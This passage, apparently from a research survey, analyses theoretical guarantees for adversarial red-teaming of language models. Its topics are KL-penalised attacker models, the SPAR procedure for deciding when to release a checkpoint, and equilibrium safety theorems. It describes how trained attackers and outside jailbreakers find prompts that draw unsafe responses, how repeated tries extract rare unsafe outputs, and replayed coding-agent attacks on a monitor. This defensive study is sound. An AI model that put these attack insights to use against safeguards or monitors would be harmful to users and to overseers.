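Running Hedge on the stand-ins is rarely practical because the proof requires up to (41/ε)<sup>d</sup> of them, or about 10<sup>761</sup> when d = 100 and ε = 10<sup>−6</sup>.

A faster approach assumes that the developer has a training routine that finds the best defence for any labelled set of prompts. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that calls this routine once per round. Before each call, the algorithm adds a random number of randomly labelled prompts from the base distribution to the record of past attacks. These extra examples keep the chosen defence from changing too abruptly when a new attack arrives. If the only choices are to comply or refuse, regret is at most of order √(Td/√σ), ignoring logarithmic factors.

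This bound depends on a power of 1/σ, while the slower method's bound depends only on a logarithm. Haghtalab, Han and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable, since any algorithm that runs in much less than √(d/σ) time can be forced into regret of order √(T√(d/σ)). Block and colleagues independently proved a similar result, that an algorithm that has to choose its defence before seeing the prompt can't guarantee an average regret below 1/200 in much less than 1/√σ time.

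Training a neural network only approximates the routine that these algorithms need. The bounds with √σ are therefore optimistic for a language model.

### Smoothness from a KL penalty

The papers on smooth attackers don't discuss red-teaming, but training attackers with a KL penalty is a natural way for the smoothness assumption to arise. This link is derived from the two sets of results and is not a published theorem about language models.

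As described earlier, the ideal attacker against a fixed defender samples each prompt x with probability

q(x) = μ(x)e<sup>r(x)/β</sup> / Z

where μ is the reference model, r is the expected reward, β is the weight of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then e<sup>r(x)/β</sup> is at most e<sup>1/β</sup>. Z is the average of e<sup>r/β</sup> over the reference model's prompts, so it is at least 1. Therefore

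q(x)/μ(x) ≤ e<sup>1/β</sup>

and the attacker is smooth with σ = e<sup>−1/β</sup>, using the reference model as the base. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses the corresponding limit, e<sup>R/β</sup>, for rewards up to R. The developer can sample from the reference model, so the base is known. If the attacker rewrites seed prompts drawn from a fixed distribution, the same limit applies to each seed and its rewrite together.

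The table gives the resulting average regret for a defence with VC dimension 100 after a million rounds. It leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors, so the last two columns are only rough estimates.

| β | ln(1/σ) | 1/σ | Slow method | Fast algorithm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.7 × 10<sup>43</sup> | 0.10 | 7 × 10<sup>8</sup> |

The last entry is far above 1, so it gives no guarantee. The slow method still has a meaningful bound at β = 0.01, but nobody could run it. A stronger penalty would make the attacker smoother, but would also keep it closer to prompts the reference model already writes.

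The fast bound can remain useful under a weak penalty if the reference model already finds successful attacks. Suppose a share p of its prompts earn the full reward of 1. Then Z is at least pe<sup>1/β</sup>, so q(x)/μ(x) is at most 1/p, however small β is. If one prompt in 1,000 succeeds every time, 1/σ is at most 1,000 and the fast algorithm's entry in the table would be about 0.06. As the defender improves, p falls and 1/p rises, so the smoothness guarantee tends to be worst when successful attacks have become rare and the attacker has to search hardest for them.

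Conversations weaken the guarantee further. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, notes that a simple limit on the ratio holds when each action has a predictable result, as when a model adds one token to its own text. The limit holds because the probability ratios for the separate steps combine into one that depends only on the total reward. This argument fails when the next state is partly random, as in a conversation, where the attacker can't predict the defender's reply exactly.

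If the attacker receives a reward between 0 and 1 only at the end, each message can be up to e<sup>1/β</sup> times as likely as under the reference model. A simple upper bound on this ratio for a sequence of ten messages is therefore e<sup>10/β</sup>. With β = 0.1, ln(1/σ) rises from 10 for one message to 100 for ten. The distribution of whole conversations also changes when the defender changes, even if the attacker stays at its reference model, so there is no single fixed base distribution. For random transitions, Liu proves a weaker form of coverage, in which an event with probability p under the ideal policy may have a probability closer to a power of p under the reference.

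### Trained attackers and outsiders

Real training rarely reaches the ideal attacker, but the KL divergence is still bounded if the trained attacker scores at least as high as the reference model on the penalised objective. This objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The reference model scores at least 0, because its reward is at least 0 and its divergence from itself is zero. The trained attacker's reward is at most 1, so its KL divergence is at most 1/β.

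However, KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so it can be small even when one ratio is enormous. Suppose an attacker behaves like the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise sends one specific prompt that the reference model would write once in 10<sup>100</sup> attempts. Its KL divergence is about 2.2, well within the limit of 10 for β = 0.1, but its 1/σ is about 10<sup>98</sup>.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, study attackers with a limit on KL divergence alone. When the limit is 1/β, their regret bound is of order T<sup>2/3</sup>(d/β)<sup>1/3</sup>. For VC dimension 100 and a million rounds, the bound on average regret is about 0.10 for β = 0.1 and 0.22 for β = 0.01, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Block and Polyanskiy leave open whether a better bound is possible. The average regret of their fast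 algorithm shrinks much more slowly, as 1/(β ln T). Even ignoring its other factors, reaching 0.1 with β = 0.1 would take more than 10<sup>43</sup> rounds.

This weaker assumption is easier to check because a developer can estimate the KL divergence from the attacker's own samples, using the probabilities that both models assign to each prompt. Sampling can't establish the maximum ratio, since the worst prompt may never appear, but it can show that an attacker is far from smooth. For example, Perez and colleagues trained an attacker that put "invisible" in 78% of its questions. If only one in 10,000 of the reference model's questions contained that word, 1/σ would have to be at least 7,800.

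An outside attacker has no KL penalty. Someone who finds a working jailbreak can paste it into every conversation, and 1/σ is then one divided by the reference model's probability of writing that text. For a 200-token prompt whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, 1/σ is 10<sup>600</sup>. Its logarithm is only about 1,400, so for a defence with VC dimension 100, the slow method would still reduce average regret to 0.1 after roughly 14 million rounds. But those rounds would have to include the outsider's attacks and the judge's verdicts on them, with the defender updating after each one. Training against a penalised attacker doesn't provide those attacks or verdicts, and a jailbreak that the attacker's reference model would almost never write may not come up at all.

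## Guarantees about the next round while the opponent is still adapting

A developer who is about to release a model wants to know whether it will resist the next attack, but external and policy regret measure only past losses. Lyu and Xu directly study the decision to commit to a strategy. In their setting, a player tries out strategies in practice games against an opponent that learns from every game. At some point the player stops and either picks one strategy for the next game or picks none. With more practice, the player learns more about the strategies, but the opponent also learns how they work.

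In red-teaming, the developer would be the player, and each strategy would be a frozen version of the defender. A version wins a game if the judge accepts its response to an attack.

### Value, validity and success

The value of a version after n practice games is its probability of winning game n + 1, given everything that has happened so far. The developer sees only wins and losses, never the value itself. If the judge gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a win or loss, the value is the expected score, and the theorems hold with the same constants.

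The developer chooses a target q, such as 0.9, and a tolerance ε, such as 0.05. A procedure is valid if, with probability at most ε, it selects a version whose value is below q at the moment of selection. It is successful if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it selects a version whose value is at least q within the allowed N games. Validity is of little use without success, because a procedure that never selects anything is valid.

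Validity requires one assumption about the attacker, which Lyu and Xu call persistence. Once a version's value has dropped below q, it stays at or below q for as long as the developer keeps using that version. That is, an attacker that has learned to beat a version keeps that ability while it still faces that version. Before then, the value can move freely above q and drop at any speed. It can also recover if the developer switches to other versions for a while.

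Success needs two further assumptions, because no procedure can find a good version if none exists or if the attacker can ruin them all at once. At least one version must start with a value of q + Δ or more, and no value may fall by more than λ in a single game. The procedure must remain valid even if these assumptions are false.

A valid procedure selects a wrong version in at most 5% of all runs, but the share of its selections that are wrong can be higher. If every version is below the target, all of its selections are wrong.

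### Why past wins are not enough

Suppose a version has won 950 of 1,000 practice games. Its value stays at 0.95 if the attacker carries on as before, but drops to 0.5 if the attacker has just found a certain jailbreak. The record is the same in either case, because each game reflects the attacker as it was before that game. One more game would give some evidence of the change, but it would also give the attacker another chance to learn.

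Ordinary statistical safeguards don't cover the next round when the opponent is still adapting. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents tests that limit false positives regardless of how the auditor chooses the cases or when the auditor stops. But a test can only assess the behaviour that produced its data, and the opponent may change in ways that matter after the last observation.

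Lyu and Xu prove that no procedure can be both valid and successful if its stopping time depends only on the wins and losses. The proof compares two attackers:

1. The first keeps the value at 0.95 forever. Let a be the probability that the procedure selects the version against this attacker.
2. The second also keeps the value at 0.95, but lowers it to zero as soon as the procedure stops. It can do this because it sees the same wins and losses and can work out when the procedure will stop.
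3. Until that moment, the two attackers produce every sequence of results with the same probability. The procedure therefore also selects the version with probability a against the second attacker, and is wrong every time.
4. Validity requires a to be at most ε, while success against the first attacker requires a to be at least 1 − ε. Both cannot hold when ε is less than 1/2.

Tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to select the version doesn't help, because *a* already includes that chance. The developer has to keep the stopping time itself secret. *A Theory of Selective Prediction* (Qiao and Valiant, 2019) shows a similar result for forecasting, where a forecaster who always predicts at the same time can be forced into an expected squared error of at least 1/64, no matter how long the sequence is.

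An attacker that can't see the stopping time can still guess it. For example, it could decide in advance to lower the value right after game 500, so a valid procedure can select the version at that point with probability at most ε. The same limit applies to every other stopping point, so with ε = 0.05, a 95% chance of selection requires at least 19 possible stopping points. A developer who will consider release only after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 games can't have both guarantees. *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* (2025) studies the corresponding forecasting problem, where the forecaster may stop only at certain times.

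### A secret block and a secret threshold

The developer can hide the stopping time by dividing the practice games into 40 equal blocks and secretly picking one at random. The developer plays to the end of that block and selects the version if its wins within the block reach a threshold that a version with a value of exactly q would reach at most 2.5% of the time. The value drops below q for the first time in at most one block, and the developer has at most a 1 in 40 chance of picking that block. If the value dropped in an earlier block, the version has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, so the total risk of selecting a version whose value has dropped below q is at most 5%.

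This method ignores the results from all the other blocks. Lyu and Xu's own rule, the Sequential Private Accumulated-excess Rule (SPAR), uses every game:

1. Draw a secret threshold U at random between 0 and 1. Start a running score K at a cap κ, which is slightly less than ε, and start a total S at 0.
2. After each win, multiply K by 1 + δ/q. After each loss, multiply it by 1 − δ/(1 − q). Here δ is a small number, set to Δ/4 in the theorem.
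3. If K is now above κ, add the excess to S and put K back to κ.
4. Select the version as soon as S reaches U. If that hasn't happened after L games, select nothing.

Each multiplier in step 2 is the probability of that result for a version with value q + δ divided by its probability for a version with value q. With q = 0.9 and δ = 0.0125, a win multiplies K by about 1.014 and a loss multiplies it by 0.875, so about ten wins offset one loss. A version with a value of 0.95 averages 19 wins per loss, so S keeps growing. A version with a value of 0.9 averages only nine, so K tends to fall below the cap and S grows less and less often.

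The attacker can calculate S exactly from the wins and losses, but it doesn't know U. Because U is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that SPAR selects the version during a stretch of games is at most the expected growth of S over that stretch. Proving validity therefore only requires limiting how much S can grow once the value has dropped.

After the drop, persistence keeps the chance of winning at or below q. If the chance is 0.9, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.0139 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 1, and if the chance is lower, the average is below 1. The sum K + S therefore doesn't rise on average. K is at most κ when the value drops and never goes below zero, so S gains at most κ on average from then on. The game in which the drop happens can add at most κδ/q more. SPAR sets κ so that these two amounts total at most ε, which makes κ about 0.049 in this example.

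### What the guarantee costs

Ignoring constants, SPAR needs q(1 − q)/(εΔ²) games, and the starting margin has to last at least that long. Lyu and Xu prove that no other procedure can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the attacker could never change, about q(1 − q) ln(1/ε)/Δ² games would be enough.

If q = 0.9 and Δ = 0.05, then q(1 − q)/Δ² is 36. In 36 games, a version with value 0.95 wins 34.2 on average and one with value 0.9 wins 32.4, a difference of only one standard deviation. If the attacker lowers the value at the start of a 36-game stretch, the developer often won't notice by the end of it. So the developer must keep the chance of selecting the version in any one stretch to not much more than 5%, and needs about 20 stretches, or 720 games. For the margin to last that long, λ has to be below 0.05/720, or about 0.00007.

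| Tolerance ε | Games needed if the attacker may adapt | Largest λ | Games needed if it never changes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 720 | 0.00007 | 108 |
| 0.01 | 3,600 | 0.000014 | 166 |
| 0.001 | 36,000 | 0.0000014 | 249 |

The developer needs the larger number even if the attacker turns out never to adapt, because the procedure has to be valid if the attacker does adapt.

These figures set all constants to one, and the proven constants are much less favourable. With ε = 0.05, SPAR may need up to 25,600 games under the theorem, which also requires λ to be below about 0.0000005. SPAR would often finish much sooner. Against an attacker that holds the value at 0.95, S grows by about 0.0003 a game with these settings, so the average wait would be about 1,600 games. The matching lower bound covers only margins up to (1 − q)/8, which is 0.0125 here, and the proven minimum is about 1/570 of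 SPAR's limit. The 720 games are therefore a rough indication of scale.

### Choosing among several versions

With K versions to choose from, running SPAR on each would take many games. Lyu and Xu's second procedure, Screen-then-SPAR, first tries every version for two games, then every version for four, then eight and so on, skipping trials so short that even a perfect record would not be convincing. A version passes if its share of wins is far enough above q, and the required gap shrinks as the trials get longer. The first version to pass goes on to SPAR, which can use the whole remaining budget. If SPAR selects nothing, the full procedure selects nothing.

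The trials can be short because SPAR still protects against a version that passed by luck or that the attacker has since learned to beat. The total number of games is of order

[q(1 − q)/Δ²] × (KΛ + 1/ε)

where Λ is ln(K/ε) plus a very slowly growing term. The developer doesn't need to know Δ or λ. With ten versions and the numbers above, this comes to about 3,100 games, compared with 7,200 for ten separate verifications. The constant in the proof is as large as a million, so this too shows only how the cost grows.

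The best version's margin has to last longer if practice against one version helps the attacker beat the others. If it doesn't help, the margin only has to last through that version's own trials and verification, about 960 games in this example. If every game can help the attacker against every version, the margin has to last through all 3,100. Checkpoints from a single training run probably share many weaknesses, so comparing them is likely to be closer to the second case.

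### Simulations and rock-paper-scissors

Lyu and Xu simulated three kinds of opponent, with q = 0.6 and ε = 0.05. Each time, every strategy but one had a constant value of 0.55. In the first two cases, the remaining strategy started at 0.80, fell to 0.62 over 200 or 100 plays, stayed there through play 55,000 and then fell to 0.59. In the third, it started at 0.65 and dropped to 0.62 after 100 wins and to 0.50 after 100,000. All four methods used the same short trials and differed only in how they verified the strategy that passed. The table gives the percentage of 20,000 runs in which each method selected a strategy that still met the target.

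| Method | Decline over 200 plays | Decline over 100 plays | Drops after wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SPAR | 94.5 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Likelihood-ratio test | 79.6 | 78.6 | 53.3 |
| Secret block | 29.1 | 30.1 | 49.9 |
| Binomial test | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The binomial test uses every remaining game before it decides. In about 95% of runs in the first setting and about 97% in the second, it selected a strategy that had already fallen below the target, because tens of thousands of old wins outweighed the recent decline.

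Neither SPAR nor the likelihood-ratio test made a wrong selection, but the test selected less often. It was set to detect a value of 0.65, so its evidence tends to shrink while the true value is 0.62, and a lower setting might have done better. None of the simulated opponents tried to predict when the player would stop, which is the weakness the impossibility proof exploits. The simulations therefore show that SPAR is efficient but don't test its main advantage.

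The second test used matches from *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024), in which 21 people each played 300 rounds against a bot that learned their habits. *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) describes how this kind of bot works. It keeps a count of three habits. After playing rock, for example, a person can stay with rock, go to paper (which beats rock) or go to scissors (which rock beats). The bot predicts that the person will follow their most frequent habit and plays whatever beats the predicted move.

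Lyu and Xu started from the bot's counts after round 100 and let each procedure choose the later moves, with the three habits as its strategies. With 80 more rounds and a target of 0.55, Screen-then-SPAR made a correct selection in 8.81% of replays, compared with 4.76% for the likelihood-ratio test. With 200 rounds, Screen-then-SPAR's rate fell to 1.55% and the other methods never selected anything. The larger budget lengthened the first trial from two rounds to 32, which gave the bot time to learn the strategy before verification began.

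The low rates are unsurprising, because this bot adapts too abruptly for the success theorem to apply. If one habit has the highest count, exactly one of the three strategies is certain to win. Each use of that strategy raises its count, and when its count ties the highest, the strategy's value drops from 1 to 1/2 or less in a single round.

Lyu and Xu also replayed recorded attacks by coding agents against a monitor that became stricter, and wrong selections by Screen-then-SPAR stayed within the tolerance.

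### Choosing a defended checkpoint

To apply this to red-teaming, a developer would freeze a checkpoint, let the attacker keep training against it, and use SPAR to decide when to release the checkpoint. The attacker-only mode of Bullwinkel and colleagues is close to this, since it trains the attacker against a frozen defender. If the developer also trained the defender during the test, each update would create a new strategy, and earlier wins would no longer be evidence about the current one.

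Persistence has some support. Wallace and colleagues found that later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, even against old defenders. However, *FORK* (2026) alternated four updates of an attacker with four updates of a guardrail, then tested every attacker against every guardrail. The third attacker was the strongest against the original guardrail and the first two updated ones, so the fourth was weaker than the third against all three. This doesn't strictly violate persistence, because the attacker had switched to a newer guardrail in between. The comparison also used only the 65 task pairs from training.

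An attacker could still get worse against a single frozen checkpoint if its own training becomes unstable. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) notes that its experiment needs an attacker that remains usable throughout training, and it modifies the updates to keep them stable. Lyu and Xu leave open how much the resulting recoveries in value would increase the risk of a wrong selection, but their proof suggests a rough limit. In the example with q = 0.9, each game at a value of 0.905 after the first drop adds at most about 0.00003 to the risk, so a thousand such games would raise the limit from 5% to about 8.4%. A hundred games at 0.95 would have the same effect.

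The limit on the speed of adaptation is harder to defend. An attacker that finds a general jailbreak can cut a checkpoint's value from 0.95 to nearly zero in one update. Bullwinkel and colleagues train their attacker first on single messages and then on longer conversations, where it learns to escalate. A change like that could also cause a sudden drop. Small jumps are harmless for a single checkpoint, because the success proof only requires its value to stay above q + Δ/2 throughout the test. After a large jump, SPAR may never select the checkpoint, but the 5% limit on wrong selections still holds.

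A more serious problem is that the theorem treats the release as one more game against the same attacker, which gets no signal that practice has ended. Developers can easily withhold that signal from a model trained as an attacker, but the public knows when a model comes out. Someone who found a jailbreak during a public test could save it for the release, and it would not appear in any record of the practice games.

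The guarantee also covers only the next game. If the value is exactly 0.9 at release and can fall by 0.00007 with each further attack, it could be 0.83 after 1,000 attacks. A target of 0.9 allows one attack in ten to succeed, and stricter targets quickly become impractical. With q = 0.999, Δ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.05, the developer would need about 80,000 games even with all constants set to one, and λ would have to be below about 6 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. Lyu and Xu suggest that a player choosing a strategy for several games might prefer a small, lasting advantage to a large, brief one, but they don't yet have a procedure for making that choice.

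## What equilibrium theorems for language models prove

SPAR certifies one frozen checkpoint for one more attack, and it allows some failures. Several teams that train attackers and defenders together have tried to prove something much stronger, that the defender responds safely to every possible prompt if training ends at an equilibrium. A real run may not reach an equilibrium, and even at an exact one, the guarantee depends on how the judge scores refusals, whether the defender's responses are random, and which kind of equilibrium the theorem assumes.

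### The Self-RedTeam theorem

In the game that Liu and colleagues analyse, the judge gives every response a reward between −1 and 1. An unsafe response gets −1 and a safe one gets at least 0. A plain refusal gets 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender tries to raise the average reward and the attacker tries to lower it. Theorem 1 states that at any Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt has a reward of at least 0, so it is safe.

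The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at the equilibrium some prompt x draws an unsafe response, with a reward of −1.
2. The attacker could send x every time and bring the average reward down to −1. An equilibrium attacker can't gain by changing, so the average must already be −1.
3. The defender could refuse everything, which would give an average of at least 0 whatever the attacker sends.
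4. The defender would therefore gain by changing, so this was not an equilibrium.

The proof needs both players because prompts that the attacker never sends don't affect the average, so the defender could handle them badly without changing it. Step 2 covers these prompts, because the attacker would switch to any prompt that worked.

Liu and colleagues say their assumption about refusals is consistent with most reward models used in safety fine-tuning, which rate both harmlessness and helpfulness.

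### Random responses

The proof assumes that the defender's response to a prompt is fixed, but a language model normally samples its responses. For a model that samples, the same argument shows only that the expected reward u(x) on prompt x is at least 0. The model can meet this bound and still sometimes respond unsafely, because the rewards for good responses can offset those for unsafe ones.

Suppose there are only two prompts. Weapon asks for something so dangerous that no response beats a refusal. Medicine has a safe, helpful answer worth 1 and a dangerous answer worth −1. The attacker always sends Weapon, and the defender always refuses it. If the attacker sent Medicine, the defender would give the dangerous answer half the time and the safe one otherwise. These strategies still form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker would get an average reward of 0 from either prompt, so it has no reason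 to switch, and the defender gains nothing by improving its response to a prompt it never receives.

Training can at best come close to an equilibrium, so the approximate case matters more than the exact one. Let V be the average reward at an ε-equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy.

- The attacker could always send x, so u(x) ≥ V − ε.
- The defender could always refuse, so V ≥ −ε.

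Together these give u(x) ≥ −2ε. If a share p of the responses to x are unsafe and the safe ones have an average reward of h, then u(x) = (1 − p)h − p, and therefore

**p ≤ (h + 2ε)/(1 + h)**

| ε | h = 0 | h = 0.5 | h = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 35% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 40% | 55% |

The safety guarantee weakens as the judge rewards helpfulness more. The limit is 2ε if safe responses are worth no more than a refusal, and 1/2 + ε if they earn the full reward of 1.

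The limit is much tighter on prompts that the attacker sends. The defender would gain at least 1 each time it replaced an unsafe response with a refusal, so unsafe responses can occur in at most a share ε of games. With ε = 0.01, a prompt that accounts for half of the attacks can draw an unsafe response at most 2% of the time. A defender that fails in 1% of training games could still fail 51% of the time on a prompt that the attacker never sends.

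### The reward used in training

Self-RedTeam's actual reward differs from the one in the theorem. The defender gains *a* points if its response is harmless and loses *a* points if it is harmful. It also gains *b* points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses *b* points otherwise.

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Refuses** | a + b | a − b |
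| **Answers without harm** | a − b | a + b |
| **Answers harmfully** | −a − b | −a + b |

If a is larger than b, every harmless response scores above zero and every harmful one scores below zero. The highest score, a + b, is also available on every prompt, which removes the problem with Medicine. A defender that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart can guarantee a + b, so the average reward at equilibrium must be a + b. The attacker can't lower this average by switching prompts, so u(x) must be a + b for every x. Since no response scores higher, every response the defender ever gives must score a + b.

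At an ε-equilibrium, u(x) is at least a + b − 2ε. A harmful response scores at least 2a below the maximum, so harmful responses make up at most ε/a of the responses to any prompt. With a = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1%, compared with the 51% given above. This bound is stronger than Theorem 1 but follows from the same two deviations.

### Constraints and penalties

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues limit Theorem 1 to the zero-sum part of the reward. Training also rewards both players for using the required format and rewards the attacker for preserving the intent of the seed prompt.

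They treat these extra terms as constraints on each player's policies. Both players must follow the format. The attacker must also remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They say the theorem then applies unchanged and gives a defender that is safe against any attacker that meets the constraints.

Two steps of the proof need repair, though. A defender that refuses everything breaks the rule against refusing harmless requests, so step 3 has to use a defender that refuses only harmful prompts and answers the others safely. In step 2, an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt cannot also write harmless ones, so it can use that prompt only on seeds with a matching intent.

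The second repair makes little difference at an exact equilibrium, but it can make the approximate guarantee useless. Wen and colleagues' reinforcement learning data has 30,000 seeds. Suppose training uses that many seeds equally often, and a dangerous prompt is an acceptable rewrite of only one of them. If rewards run from −1 to 1, switching to that prompt changes the attacker's average reward by at most 2/30,000, or about 0.00007. An ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01 therefore does not limit how often the defender fails on that prompt.

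Nobody can enforce such constraints exactly on a neural network, so Liu and colleagues replace them with penalties of weight λ. As λ grows without limit, the penalised game becomes the constrained one. For a large but finite λ, they cite a standard result bounding the error, but they don't calculate the bound. They take the defender's harmlessness win rate of nearly 100% during training as a sign that the penalties are strong enough. That rate covers only prompts that came up in training, where the guarantee was already tightest.

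Another difficulty is that Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both the attacker and the defender. Each step of the proof changes one player while holding the other fixed, but in Self-RedTeam, updating the defender also changes the attacker.

### A defender that is optimal on every prompt

Wen and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium. In their game, the attacker chooses a prompt and the defender sees it before responding. A subgame-perfect equilibrium has two conditions:

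- On every prompt, including those the attacker never sends, the defender's policy gives the highest possible expected reward.
- The attacker's policy is optimal against that defender.

They call a response safe if its reward is at least 0, and they assume that every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal. They prove that at a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every response the defender gives with positive probability is safe.

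To prove it, let M be the highest reward that any response to a given prompt can earn. The defender could always give that response, so its optimal expected reward is M. Its expected reward can equal M only if every response it gives with positive probability earns M. Because the fallback is available, M is at least 0, so all of these responses are safe. The proof also requires that a best response exists, which is guaranteed if responses have a maximum length.

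Wen and colleagues claim that this is stronger than Liu and colleagues' theorem, which they restate as a guarantee about expected reward. They are right for random responses. Their definition excludes the defender that tosses a coin on Medicine, because always giving the helpful answer would earn more. But the extra strength comes from assuming that the defender is optimal even on prompts that never arrive, whereas Liu and colleagues use the attacker's incentives to draw a conclusion about those prompts. Wen and colleagues also describe the earlier game as simultaneous-move, although its defender conditions on the prompt too.

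The stricter condition is also more robust to small errors. If unsafe responses have a reward of −1 and the defender is within ε of the optimum on every prompt, the share of unsafe responses is at most ε/(1 + M), which is never more than ε. However, a developer would have to show that the defender is within ε on each prompt separately, which can't be inferred from a good average over training games.

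A standard language model can't meet the exact condition unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens when sampling. Otherwise, every possible next token has some probability, however small, and so does every unsafe response. Wen and colleagues also train with a KL penalty, which the theorem leaves out.

### AdvGame's unique equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues do include the KL penalty in their game. They chose a general-sum payoff so that the attacker couldn't win by making the defender produce gibberish.

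This is a good argument about training, but a weaker one about the equilibrium, where the defender would choose a proper deflection over gibberish because the deflection gets a higher reward.

The equilibrium result assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. For each prompt, the penalty curves the defender's objective so that it has exactly one maximum. As with the ideal attacker under a KL penalty, the probability of response y is then proportional to

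π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) e<sup>R(y)/β</sup>

Here π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) is the reference model's probability of y, and R(y) is the reward. This optimum doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends the prompt. Once the defender is fixed, the attacker's problem for each seed is similar and also has a single solution. The game therefore has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

The penalty on the attacker also helps with prompts the attacker might otherwise never send. A penalised attacker keeps some probability on every prompt that its reference model can generate and that preserves the seed's meaning, so an equilibrium defender has to respond optimally to all of them.

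However, the equilibrium defender's optimal policy depends on the original seed and on whether that seed is harmful. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that the trained defender receives only the attacker's prompt and has to infer the rest.

Suppose the attacker writes the same ambiguous prompt from a harmful seed 60% of the time and from a benign seed the rest of the time. The defender earns 1 for deflecting when the seed is harmful or complying when it is benign, and 0 otherwise, so deflecting earns 0.6 on average and complying earns 0.4. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to do either, the best policy still complies 12% of the time. If the harmful share falls to 50%, it complies half the time. The defender's best response therefore depends on what the attacker does, so the argument for a unique equilibrium no longer works. Wen and colleagues' refusal reward also depends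 on the seed, although the reward in their theorem depends only on the prompt and the response.

### Unsafe responses that remain under a KL penalty

A unique equilibrium can still be unsafe. Under the formula above, the odds of an unsafe response are the reference model's odds multiplied by e<sup>−Δ/β</sup>, where Δ is the reward gap between safe and unsafe responses. These odds are zero only if the gap is infinite or the reference model already assigns unsafe responses zero probability.

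Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe response, the gap is 1 and β is 0.1, the value that Paulus and colleagues use. The equilibrium defender then gives an unsafe response with probability e<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.000045. Someone who sends the same prompt 10,000 times, with independent responses, has a 36% chance of getting at least one. With β = 0.1 throughout:

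| Reference model's unsafe share | Reward gap | Unsafe share at equilibrium | Chance of at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 | 0.0000002% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0045% | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.45% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.67% | almost 100% |

Attackers will look for prompts like those in the last two rows, where the reference model is weak or the judge barely distinguishes between the responses. Reducing β helps a great deal. At β = 0.01, the value Self-RedTeam uses, the 36% in the second row falls to effectively zero. But a smaller β also lets the defender drift further from the reference model.

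AdvGame's main version has no explicit reward. A judge compares two responses, and the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that it prefers the safe one. A gap of 1 means the judge prefers the safe response 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the defender's odds of responding safely are the reference model's odds multiplied by the tenth power of the judge's odds. If the reference model is equally likely to respond safely or unsafely, the defender's probability of an unsafe response is about 10<sup>−20</sup> when the judge prefers the safe response 99% of the time, and 1.7% when the judge prefers it 60% of the time.

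Paulus and colleagues' other preference-based version, AdvGame-IPO-MD, maximises the probability of winning the comparison, which can't exceed 1. Suppose the judge always prefers safe responses to unsafe ones and is otherwise indifferent. Giving a safe response instead of an unsafe one then raises the probability of winning by exactly 1/2, from 0 to 1/2 against a safe response and from 1/2 to 1 against an unsafe one, so the difference doesn't depend on how often the opposing policy is safe. In the game as they define it, with β = 0.1 and a defender that starts with even odds of responding safely or unsafely, the equilibrium defender is therefore unsafe 0.67% of the time even though the judge never makes a mistake. An attacker has about a 49% chance of getting at least one unsafe response in 100 tries.

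A developer could prevent this by always choosing the most likely token, so that repeating a prompt gives the same response. The attacker would then have to change the wording.

### Earlier equilibrium claims

Two earlier papers proved more about convergence but drew no conclusion from their equilibrium results about the safety of individual responses. In the first, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), Ma, Yang and colleagues model red-teaming as a zero-sum game played over several turns of conversation. Their Gamified Red-teaming Solver keeps a growing collection of attackers and defenders. In each iteration, it trains a new attacker against the current mixture of defenders and a new defender against the current mixture of attackers, adds both to the collection, and computes new mixtures from a table of payoffs between all the saved models.

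This avoids the loop in the Strict and Lenient game. If the collection starts with Lenient and Disguise, the first iteration adds Strict and the second adds Bait. The solver has kept the older models, so it can then find the equilibrium, which is 60% Strict and has a loss of 0.38.

Ma and colleagues state that the solver converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if its bonus for diverse attacks is concave and the bonus's weight shrinks to zero. They base this on the solver's similarity to generalised weakened fictitious play, a procedure in which each player keeps moving towards an approximate best response to the other. The resulting defender is a mixture of models. They measure progress by exploitability, the total that the two sides could gain if each switched to a best response to the other's current strategy. In practice those responses have to be found by reinforcement learning,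 and if it produces a weak attacker, the measured exploitability is lower than the true value.

Their payoffs also add up over the conversation. If the defender scores -1 for a toxic reply and 1 for a non-toxic reply, its total for a three-turn conversation with one toxic reply is still 1. Liu and colleagues' argument would limit only the total, so it would guarantee even less about each reply.

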